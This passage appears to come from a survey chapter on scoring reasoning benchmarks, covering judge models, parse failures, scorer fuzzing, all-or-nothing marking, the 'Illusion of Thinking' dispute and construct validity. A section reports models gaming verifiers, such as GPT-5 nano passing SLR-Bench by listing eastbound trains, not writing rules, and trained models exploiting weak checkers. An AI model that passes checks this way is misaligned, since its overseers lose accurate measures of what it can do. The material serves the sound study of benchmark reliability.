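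The choice of judge model matters little if the model is strong. Sharma and colleagues used three recent models as judges, and switching between them changed no solver's score by more than 1.6 points. Of two much smaller judges, one was 14 points more lenient than the main judge and the other was 8 points stricter. Strong judges can still make the same mistakes, but running the exact match first limits the effect, since the judge then grades only the answers that the exact match rejected.

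Publishing the raw replies lets other people correct the marks. Xiao and Cai could rescore the tax answers without generating new ones because they had kept the replies. PetriBench releases every reply, together with the answer its parser extracted and whether parsing failed. Saved replies don't help if the model never generated an answer. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, generation stopped at the first line break, which for Qwen3.6 came before any answer. They had to run the model again, and its score rose by 85.9 points.

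Reporting parse failures separately takes almost no work and shows how much they could affect the score. If 60% of a model's replies are marked right and 15% can't be parsed, better parsing could put the score anywhere from 60% to 75%. A five-point gap between that model and another then means little until someone has read the failed replies. Sharma and colleagues recovered many such answers by sending a second request for just the answer. Grok 4.7 had put its answer on the required line in only 94 of 235 first replies, and the second request produced an answer in all the other 141 cases.

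A solver-graded benchmark can combine these remedies. Exact match is enough where the schema lists the permitted values, and symbolic comparison suits formulas. A person can then check the rejected answers that a model judge flags and a sample of the accepted answers.

### Testing a scorer with odd replies

Authors don't have to wait for real replies to reveal a fault. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program many strange inputs to see where it misbehaves. For a scorer, the inputs are replies whose correct mark the author already knows. Here are five for the three-house puzzle, with the marks they would get from a scorer that reads the last JSON object and compares only the nine stored cells:

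| Odd reply | Fair mark | Mark given |
|---|---|---|
| The right grid, with "PHOTOGRAPHY" in capitals | right | right |
| The right grid, followed by a blank copy of the form | right | wrong |
| The right grid, plus an invented fourth house | wrong | right |
| House 1 given twice, first with Arnold and then with Peter | wrong | right, if the JSON reader keeps the later entry |
| The right grid in ordinary sentences | depends on the instructions | wrong |

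*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automated this method. A program generates odd replies with known labels, runs each through the scorer and a stricter version of it, and records where the two disagree. Ray first tried it on scorers with deliberate faults. One mathematics scorer took the first number anywhere in the reply and accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a final-answer marker cut this to 28, adding a rule against contradictory final answers left it at 28, and tightening the numerical tolerance cut it to zero.

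A scorer for function calls in JSON needed more repairs. When it checked only that the required fields were present, it accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls. It accepted 374 when it also checked the function's name, and 187 when it checked the values. It accepted none once it also rejected extra fields, duplicate fields and any text around the JSON. Ray planted these faults, so the figures show which check catches which fault, but not how common the faults are in published benchmarks.

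Ray also tested existing software. The widely used math-verify accepted 10 of 60 replies labelled as wrong. In all ten, the right number appeared in a sentence without the required marker, so whether this is a fault depends on how strict the benchmark is meant to be. A scorer built on SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 test replies, against 90 for math-verify. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty function calls, but it couldn't parse any of them. That test contained no correct calls, so it couldn't distinguish an accurate scorer from one that rejects everything. A fuzzing set needs both wrong replies and correct replies in unusual forms.

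Fuzzing is most valuable before training, because a model that learns from a scorer's rewards tries a vast number of replies. In 94 of 100 trials in Ray's tests, a random search through a fixed pool of replies needed at most two attempts to find one that the faulty mathematics scorer wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random scoring errors mostly slow learning down, while errors that a model can trigger consistently may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, the scorer wrongly rewarded replies containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct scorer.

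## How does all-or-nothing marking shape the results?

Exact match gives a reply with one wrong entry the same mark as an empty reply. If a model rarely gets an entry wrong, this hardly affects its score on short answers, but on long answers even a tiny error rate per entry can bring the score close to zero.

### One wrong move in a thousand

Suppose an answer takes n steps and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The whole answer is then right with probability pⁿ.

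The Tower of Hanoi is a common test case. A stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, in order of size with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This requires moving all the smaller disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the smaller disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

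| Disks | Moves | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

With five disks, all three success rates are reasonably high. With ten, one model almost never succeeds and another succeeds nine times in ten, even though their accuracy per move differs by less than one percentage point.

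The formula also implies that a model's success rate falls to a chosen level s after ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is 69 steps at p = 0.99, 693 at 0.999 and 6,931 at 0.9999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task a model can finish is growing fast.

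### Sudden jumps

The same arithmetic underlies an older argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning, that seemed absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the abruptness could come from how answers were marked. As quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), they claimed that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives exact match as an example of a metric that produces such jumps.

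If four models of increasing size get 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% of the tokens right on a ten-token answer, their exact-match scores would be 0.1%, 11%, 60% and 90%. From the first model to the second, token accuracy rises by 30 points but exact match by only 11. From the second to the third, token accuracy rises by 15 points and exact match by 49, so on a chart the ability would seem to appear between those two models.

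Later work found jumps that all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models partway through training on two multiple-choice tests. It scored them on accuracy and on two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the right option and the squared error of its probabilities. All three measures improved markedly only after the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain point. Errors building up over many steps can't explain these jumps either, because picking an option is a single step.

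*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used a continuous stand-in for exact match, the loss on the worst-predicted token in the answer. Models trained on addition with different random seeds still fell into separate clusters instead of spreading out evenly. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all.

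A benchmark author who sees a jump should therefore look at a continuous score before drawing conclusions from the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating easy problems from hard ones, because averaging over both can create an apparent threshold.

### Do errors occur independently?

The pⁿ formula assumes that each cell is right or wrong independently of the others, so it can be far off even for the three-house puzzle. Someone who guesses at random but uses each value once gets any given cell right a third of the time, so the formula gives a 1 in 19,683 chance of getting all nine cells right. The real chance is 1 in 216, because once two names are in the right houses, the third must be too, and the same is true of the other attributes.

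*HyperLogic* makes it possible to test the formula on real models. Its easier set, HyperLogic-Base, has about 4.7 sub-questions per item, and an item counts as solved only if the model answers every sub-question correctly. The third column below shows the formula's predictions, calculated from the second column.

| Model | Sub-questions right | Items predicted | Items right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 70% | 77.6% |
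| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 57% | 74.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6% | 38% | 57.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82.9% | 41% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.2% | 37% | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.2% | 15% | 45.6% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 23% | 44.6% |

(The figures for Claude Opus 5 leave out items that its service refused to answer.)

All seven models scored above the prediction, by 8 to 30 points. Using the average item size makes the prediction slightly too low, but not by nearly that much. The errors must therefore be clustered in fewer items than they would be by chance. We would expect this if some items are harder than others, and if misreading one rule in the shared background makes a model get several sub-questions wrong.

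Runs without a readable answer also widen the gap for GLM-5.3. In 99 of its 585 runs, it reached the output limit of about 131,000 tokens before giving a readable answer, so it lost every sub-question in the item. If those items were of average size, GLM-5.3 got about 81% of the sub-questions right in its other runs. The formula then predicts that it would solve 37% of the items in those other runs, or about 31% of all items. The unreadable runs thus account for roughly half of the gap between the predicted 15% and the actual 45.6%.

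Strict marking also changes how the models compare. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Grok 4.6 by 10 points on sub-questions and by 25 on items. Grok is slightly ahead of Kimi K3 on sub-questions but 5 points behind on items, because Kimi's mistakes are concentrated in fewer items. When the strongest models failed an item, they usually got only one sub-question wrong. This was true of 70% of the items that GPT-5.6 Sol failed and 56% of those that Claude Opus 5 failed.

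Per-step accuracy, p, can change over a long chain of steps. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total, answering without reasoning first. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models they tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

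Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer didn't have this weakness. The extra mistakes can lower a score that gives credit for each step, but not an all-or-nothing score, which is already zero after the first mistake.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the simple formula fits long repetitive tasks poorly, and proposed another. In their account, small errors in how the model attends to earlier tokens build up over the length c of the task, and the model writes a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: a noise rate r, and a number q that reflects how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. For q = 2 it reduces to

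accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)).

The resulting curve drops more abruptly than pⁿ. If both formulas give 50% at 100 steps, then at 50 steps pⁿ gives 71% and the new formula gives 94%. At 200 steps they give 25% and 16%. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in almost every case. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, perhaps because the model changes its method with the length of the numbers. When the prompt prescribed a method, the formula fitted again. A good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right, but it shows that a sharp collapse can come from errors that build up gradually.

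### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known case of such a collapse comes from a team at Apple. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi, as above.
- Checker Jumping, in which N red and N blue checkers in a row have to change sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. This takes at least (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
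- River Crossing, in which N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The model had to reply with a full list of moves. A simulator carried out the moves one by one, checked each against the rules, and compared the final position with the goal. Any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest, but a single illegal move meant failure. The study mainly compared models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on, with versions of the same models that don't.

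The models without reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero for both kinds. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to reason less, although they mostly had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Adding the solution method to the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping made little difference. The paper concludes that these models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities" beyond certain levels of complexity.

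Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiments were at fault. The AI model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and the published version corrects errors in an early version's token calculations. The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had explained the reply was a joke and full of errors, and Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it on those grounds. Some of its objections still hold, so they deserve separate answers.

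The objection that some puzzles were unsolvable was right. The River Crossing tests used a three-person boat for four or more pairs, but with that boat the puzzle has no solution for six or more. The simulator gave every model zero on these sizes. Shojaee and colleagues drop them from the revised paper and say that six pairs need a larger boat, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They add that most models were already failing at three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves.

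At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit has room for the full Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 disks but not 13, and the revised paper drops the larger sizes. The limit can't explain the collapse at eight or nine disks, however, since the 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models deliberately stop early when they recognize that an answer will be long, and quotes a model's output to that effect. Stopping early would produce a correct but incomplete list, but in the Apple data the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 moves for eight disks and after about 100 for ten.

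**Accumulated errors.** Lawsen also makes the pⁿ argument that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. This is probably part of the explanation, but a constant error rate doesn't fit all the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10. The moves were no harder with 12 disks, because the shortest solution begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve 10 disks.

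Shojaee and colleagues answered that random token sampling isn't to blame either. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token, it failed at eight disks. With the usual random sampling, it solved 18.2% at that size and failed completely at nine. This test rules out bad luck in sampling, but not the kind of error that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which arises inside the model before any token is chosen.

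Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy, though there were too few trials to give a reliable figure. The models evidently knew the method, but the program is a textbook exercise of a few lines, and writing it doesn't show that a model can carry out the moves.

### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten trials per setting. To avoid requiring one long answer, they asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time and started each request from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, failures began at four disks, often because the copies kept moving the same disks back and forth.

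The results for River Crossing were very different. With a boat for four, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, which take up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, which the Apple team used for three pairs, so the early failures there were partly due to the models they tested. Gemini did worst with four and five pairs and a boat for three. These solutions are far shorter than the one for 100 pairs, but few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across settings, even within one puzzle.

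In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play the Tower of Hanoi move by move. The software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move, so the models didn't have to keep track of the disks. Their performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution at once, and they tended to get stuck in loops. These results come from single runs, but no reply was cut off at the token limit, which is further evidence that output length wasn't the main problem.

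Raju and Netrapalli gave their three models a simple rule for which disk to move at each turn, and relabelled the disks at random so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed with length in the same way. They attribute this to an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning, since the models had nothing to work out. Shojaee and colleagues had seen much the same result when they supplied the algorithm, but took it as a sign of a deeper limitation.

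The two sides disagree about whether carrying out a known procedure without a slip is part of reasoning, but hardly at all about what the models did. If it is, the collapse is a failure of reasoning. If reasoning means finding the procedure, a long Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a poor test of it, because the models already know the procedure or can read it in the prompt.

The sizes at which models collapse have also moved a long way since then:

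- Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the pⁿ formula, Claude and GPT-5 differ by only about 0.04 percentage points per step.
- *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocks World planning, and that the length of its reasoning grows in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The 2025 models had cut their reasoning short as puzzles got harder.
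- On ZebraLogic, OpenAI's o1 still failed more than half of the largest puzzles in early 2025. *HyperLogic* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 200 ZebraLogic puzzles in its sample. The same model solves only 13.7% of HyperLogic-Hard when it answers directly, so there are still problems beyond its reach.

Outside help can raise the limit much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, or 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a model handles one step. The system discards suspicious replies and repeats the call until one answer leads the others by a set number of votes.

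The formula shows why voting works so well. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, votes are independent and there is only one possible wrong answer. With a required lead of three votes, a step goes wrong about once in a million, and the chance of finishing all the moves is 34%. With a lead of four, that chance rises to 99%. Voting wouldn't correct a mistake that a model makes consistently, because the votes would agree on it.

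### Giving partial credit

Partial credit separates a near miss from a complete failure, and so avoids part of the cliff. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SciDocBench*, publish detailed rules for it in a test of reading scientific papers. For 38 of the 124 questions, a program compares the model's JSON with the reference piece by piece:

- A missing field scores zero, and the total is divided by the number of fields in the reply or the reference, whichever is larger.
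- If order matters, the program compares lists position by position. Otherwise it pairs up the most similar entries.
- It divides a list's score by the length of the longer list, so a model can't gain by adding extra guesses.
- A reply that the program can't parse scores zero.

Other questions have their own scoring rules. One adds 0.33 for each correct record and subtracts 0.20 for each incorrect one, which discourages guessing. Another gives 0.04 for a table in the right form and 0.12 for each of its eight rows that is entirely correct.

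An obvious way to give partial credit for the three-house puzzle is to award one ninth of a mark per correct cell. A blind guesser who uses each value once would then score 33% on average, compared with 0.5% under exact match. The rule can also give different scores to models that each miss one clue. A model that overlooks clue 3 may swap photography and gardening, which leaves seven of the nine cells right and scores 78%. A model that overlooks clue 1 may swap Arnold and Peter along with their drinks, which leaves five cells right and scores 56%.

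Marking by the share of clues satisfied would give both models five sixths of the mark, but a random grid would also get 48% on average.

An average of partial marks is also harder to interpret. The best model on SciDocBench, Claude Opus 5, scores 62.6 out of 100. It could get that score by answering 63% of the questions perfectly and failing the rest, or by getting every answer 63% right. Someone who wants to use the answers without checking them would much prefer the first. Wu and colleagues still have good reason to give partial credit, since a table with seven of its eight rows correct can save a researcher work.

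Strict marking suits puzzles where one mistake makes the answer useless, such as a plan with an illegal move. It also makes it harder to gain marks by guessing, which matters most when the score serves as a reward in training. Partial credit is better for comparing models that would all score near zero under strict marking, and for seeing whether a model is improving. Both scores come from the same replies, so a benchmark can report the strict score as its main result and the partial score beside it. For long sequences of moves, the position of the first mistake is more informative than either score, as the Apple data on 10 and 12 disks show.

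### How many instances per level?

Many claims about a collapse rest on a few dozen replies at each size. If a model's true accuracy is a, then its score on m independent instances has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a) / m),

and about 95% of the time the score will be within 1.96 standard errors of a. Near 0% or 100% this approximation breaks down. The last column of the table therefore gives the true accuracy at which a model would still fail every instance one time in twenty.

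| Instances | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy | Accuracy that could still give zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | ±13 points | 14% |
| 40 | ±15 points | ±9 points | 7% |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±4 points | 1.5% |

ZebraLogic's overall score is accurate to within about 3 points, but a score for a single size, based on 40 puzzles, could easily be off by 10. With 20 instances per level, even the shape of a curve is doubtful. A model whose true accuracy is 80% at two neighbouring levels will, by chance, score at least 15 points lower on the second about one time in six.

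The formula also assumes that the instances are different problems. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 samples per size, but there is only one standard Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, so the samples show how much the model varies from run to run on that one puzzle. SciDocBench has 496 instances made from 124 questions, each in two languages and two document formats, so the instances are not independent, as Wu and colleagues point out. If a model got the same result on all four versions of each question, the standard error would be twice what the formula gives for 496.

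Published error bars often cover only part of the uncertainty. *HyperLogic* reports GPT-5.6 Sol's item accuracy as 77.6% ± 0.6, where the ± 0.6 is the spread over three runs on the same 195 items. The standard error from the choice of items could be as large as 3 points, which is the relevant figure for estimating the model's accuracy on new items of the same kind.

For a margin of ±5 points at 50% accuracy, a benchmark needs about 400 instances per level. A generator can produce them at almost no cost, but running the models on them may be expensive. Authors can save money by first running a few instances at every level, then adding more only at the levels where accuracy starts to fall.

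## Does a right answer show that the model reasoned?

Suppose a model solves 95 of 100 newly generated logic puzzles. The stored answers are correct, the scorer works, and the answer format costs the model nothing. To conclude that the model can reason, we need four further assumptions:

1. Solving the puzzles takes reasoning.
2. No shortcut earns the mark.
3. The puzzles are new to the model.
4. A model that solves them will also do well on other tasks that take reasoning.

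Any of these can be false even if the score itself is accurate.

### What the tests claim to measure

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each one defined, tested and scored its subject.

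| What the benchmark papers do | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they test | 78.2% |
| Use exact match for at least some of the scoring | 81.3% |
| Use nothing but exact match | 40.7% |
| Give evidence that the test measures the ability | 53.4% |
| Compare the test with others of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Use error estimates or statistical tests to compare models | 16.0% |

Reasoning was the most common subject among the benchmarks reviewed, at 18.5%. Of the papers that gave a definition, 47.8% defined a contested concept. These percentages are approximate. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

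Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, as a worked example. They consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. But GSM8K's creators say the difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and the problems also need arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from any of the three. It is doubtful to conclude that a model reasons logically because it solves school math problems.

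The three-house puzzle is a similar mixture. A model has to read six sentences, make about seven deductions, keep track of the grid and fill in a form. Most people would call only the deductions reasoning, and some would object that even those follow a routine. Data can't settle that dispute, but an author can state a definition. The definition in *CLRS-Text* requires only a robust procedure that works across varied instances, and the puzzle qualifies under it.

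### Passing the checker without finding the rule

The simplest way to get a right answer without sound reasoning is by luck. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a problem that asks the solver to find a probability m/n and report m + n. The right probability is 7/22, but a solver who reasons badly and gets 9/20 is also marked correct, because both fractions give 29. Requiring a whole grid as the answer makes such coincidences much rarer.

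A systematic shortcut is more serious. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found one in the benchmark SLR-Bench. In each task, the model gets descriptions of some trains and their cars, along with whether each train goes east or west, and must write a short logical rule that explains the difference. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, and train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". People can write the same rule in many ways, so the checker applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether it gives each one the right direction.

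The reply "train 0 goes east" passes this check too, although it contains no rule. GPT-5 mini sometimes just listed the eastbound trains. GPT-5 once produced something that looked like a rule but named individual cars, so that a train goes east if it has this car, or that one, and so on.

To detect such replies, Helff and colleagues renamed the objects. Train 0 became t1 and its car became c1, but the car was still red. A rule about red cars still works after the change, while a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. A reply counts as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones. The test needs only the reply, so it also works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

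The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four tiers of difficulty. These are the results for the 250 tasks in the hardest tier. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the score each model would have received without the renaming test.

| Model | Tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Score without renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
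| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

The ordinary checker would have put GPT-5 nano, the smallest of these models, in first place.

Across all four tiers, GPT-5 mini's shortcuts rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high (though the tier counts add up to 83). Helff and colleagues suggest that models may use extra computation to find ways around the checker. This is possible, but GPT-5 mini also found far more real rules at higher effort.

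The researchers blame the shortcuts on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model trains on automatically graded problems. The comparison between models supports this only partly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models took no shortcuts, and according to the paper none of them had this training, though the researchers could only presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two OLMo-3 models certainly had this training and also took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, took 13.

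A training experiment gives better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the benchmark for about 500 steps. The ordinary checker rewarded one copy, and the checker with renamed objects rewarded the other. For the first half of the run, the first copy's reward matched what the stricter checker would have given. The two rewards then diverged, and by the end they differed by about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that a model can learn the shortcut when it is trained with a weak checker. The study covers only one kind of task, and its training experiment used only one small model. It also can't establish whether a model "knows" that it is avoiding the task.

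A weak checker doesn't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, which some wrong programs passed. The other used about a hundred newer tests per problem. In the main experiment, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the original tests rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the newer ones. An audit confirmed that 48% of these programs were wrong and found that many of the other disagreements came from problems with the tests. Yet after 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new problems than the model trained on the newer tests, and it produced wrongly rewarded programs no more often than at the start.

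The difference may come from whether the model could learn a shortcut that works across tasks. Listing the trains works on every task in SLR-Bench, so each reward reinforces a strategy that earns rewards on other tasks too. Zhang's wrong programs mostly contained ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the tests for one problem, and the untrained models already made such mistakes. Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

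### New seeds and familiar puzzles

Even when a generator makes new instances, the model may know that kind of puzzle very well. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, measured how much this familiarity helps with two famous logic grids, the "Zebra" and "Einstein" puzzles, whose solutions are on many websites. They turned each clue into symbols, so that "the dog owner drinks coffee" became A = B, and then replaced the symbols with different words, keeping the logic the same. Some versions replaced between one and all five of the categories, for example drinks with hobbies. Others kept the categories but replaced every item in them, such as yellow with azure.

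Beyer and Reed gave credit for each correct cell, and random placement would get 20% of the cells right. The GPT-4o models were almost perfect on the original Einstein puzzle, but did about as well as random placement when all the items or all the categories were different. DeepSeek-R1's score fell only when more than two categories were new. In partly disguised puzzles, it filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones, as one would expect if it was recalling the published solution.

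The study has only three versions of each disguise, leaves out replies in the wrong format, and tests models that are now old. GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score on 200 ZebraLogic puzzles can't come from recalling one famous grid, because ZebraLogic draws its categories and values at random. Disguising puzzles is still an easy check for any benchmark that uses well-known ones, because a program can swap the words and the stored answer at the same time.

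Practice on the generator itself is harder to rule out. The Reasoning Gym library is meant for training as well as testing. Stojanovski and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B with a reward of 1.0 for a right answer and a further 0.2 for a reply in the right format. A model can therefore earn a sixth of the maximum reward without solving anything, and part of the quick rise in reward at the start of training comes from learning the format. (Their test results count only right answers.)

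A developer can train a model on millions of puzzles from a public generator, then report its score on puzzles from a seed it has never seen. The score doesn't come from memorised answers, but the model has had more practice on that type of puzzle than any person ever will, and a rival model may have had none.

One remedy is to test a model on tasks it wasn't trained on. Stojanovski and colleagues trained on some tasks in a category and tested on another from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra but only from 40.3% to 42.3% in what they call cognition, which includes number sequences and visual patterns. These gains are better evidence of a general skill than gains on the training tasks would be, although each test had only 50 problems.

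### Does success carry over?

Puzzles that start from a formal structure leave out much of the work in real problems. Someone who plans hospital shifts must first decide which facts matter, what the choices are and what would count as a good plan. In ZebraLogic, the puzzle generator has already done this work. Each puzzle's introduction lists the categories and their values, every clue is relevant, and the generator writes each clue from a single constraint using a template. A model has to translate the clues back into constraints, but it never has to choose how to encode the problem.

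*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) measures part of what is missing. A generator hides a logic puzzle in a stack of invented documents, such as invoices, receipts and a photograph with a note on the back, and a solver proves that the puzzle has only one solution. In one version the prompt states the question, while in another it only tells the model to work out what the documents require and do it. To succeed, a model must get every fact right and take the action that a rule in the documents requires.

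Leaving out the question lowered most models' scores by 9 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 was second best of 25 models at recovering the facts, but it completed only 22% of the tasks without a question. Grok 4.6 did equally well with or without the question, and GPT-6 Sol did 14 points better without it. However, the paper reports that GPT-6 Sol's success rate without a question was 75% overall but at least 95% at every level of difficulty, and these figures can't both be right. The benchmark also tests only some of the missing work, because its generator, too, starts with constraints and turns them into clues. Eisner acknowledges that a lab could train a model on the generator and weaken the test.

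Benchmark authors often respond to doubts about transfer by reporting correlations with other benchmarks. In *The Token Games* (2026), models compete in puzzle duels that use no problems written by people. The resulting ranking correlates at 0.69 to 0.84 with rankings on five established benchmarks, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues also find that scores on their generated language puzzles broadly follow scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

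This shows that solving generated puzzles isn't an isolated skill, but it doesn't show that the puzzles measure reasoning, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Reasoning tests often didn't agree with each other more than with tests of knowledge, as they should if they measured something distinct.

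The answers to individual questions also showed that two reasoning benchmarks were, on average, slightly less alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Desai and colleagues predicted these answers from either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, using separate scores improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark.

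Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Much of this effect came from tests that use a language model as the judge, which clustered together. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing the tests, so there may still be a separate reasoning ability that their comparison missed. Even so, a benchmark author who reports a correlation of 0.8 with a respected reasoning test should also report the correlation with a test of plain knowledge.

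Training experiments test transfer more directly, because they change one model and measure what else improves. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on one category of puzzles at a time and tested it on others. Accuracy rose in 13 of 16 comparisons and fell in the other three.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8% | 52.9% |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8% | 23.2% |
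| Games | Algebra | 23.8% | 45.6% |
| Logic | Graphs | 19.8% | 28.9% |
| Logic | Games | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Algebra | ARC (abstract visual patterns) | 6.5% | 4.2% |

Some of the larger gains may come from better formatting, since all of these tasks use the same answer format and training rewarded models for using it. Tests from outside the library avoid that problem. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 and 0.5 points on the same tests, which could easily be chance. So the skill carries over unevenly, and these are very small models.

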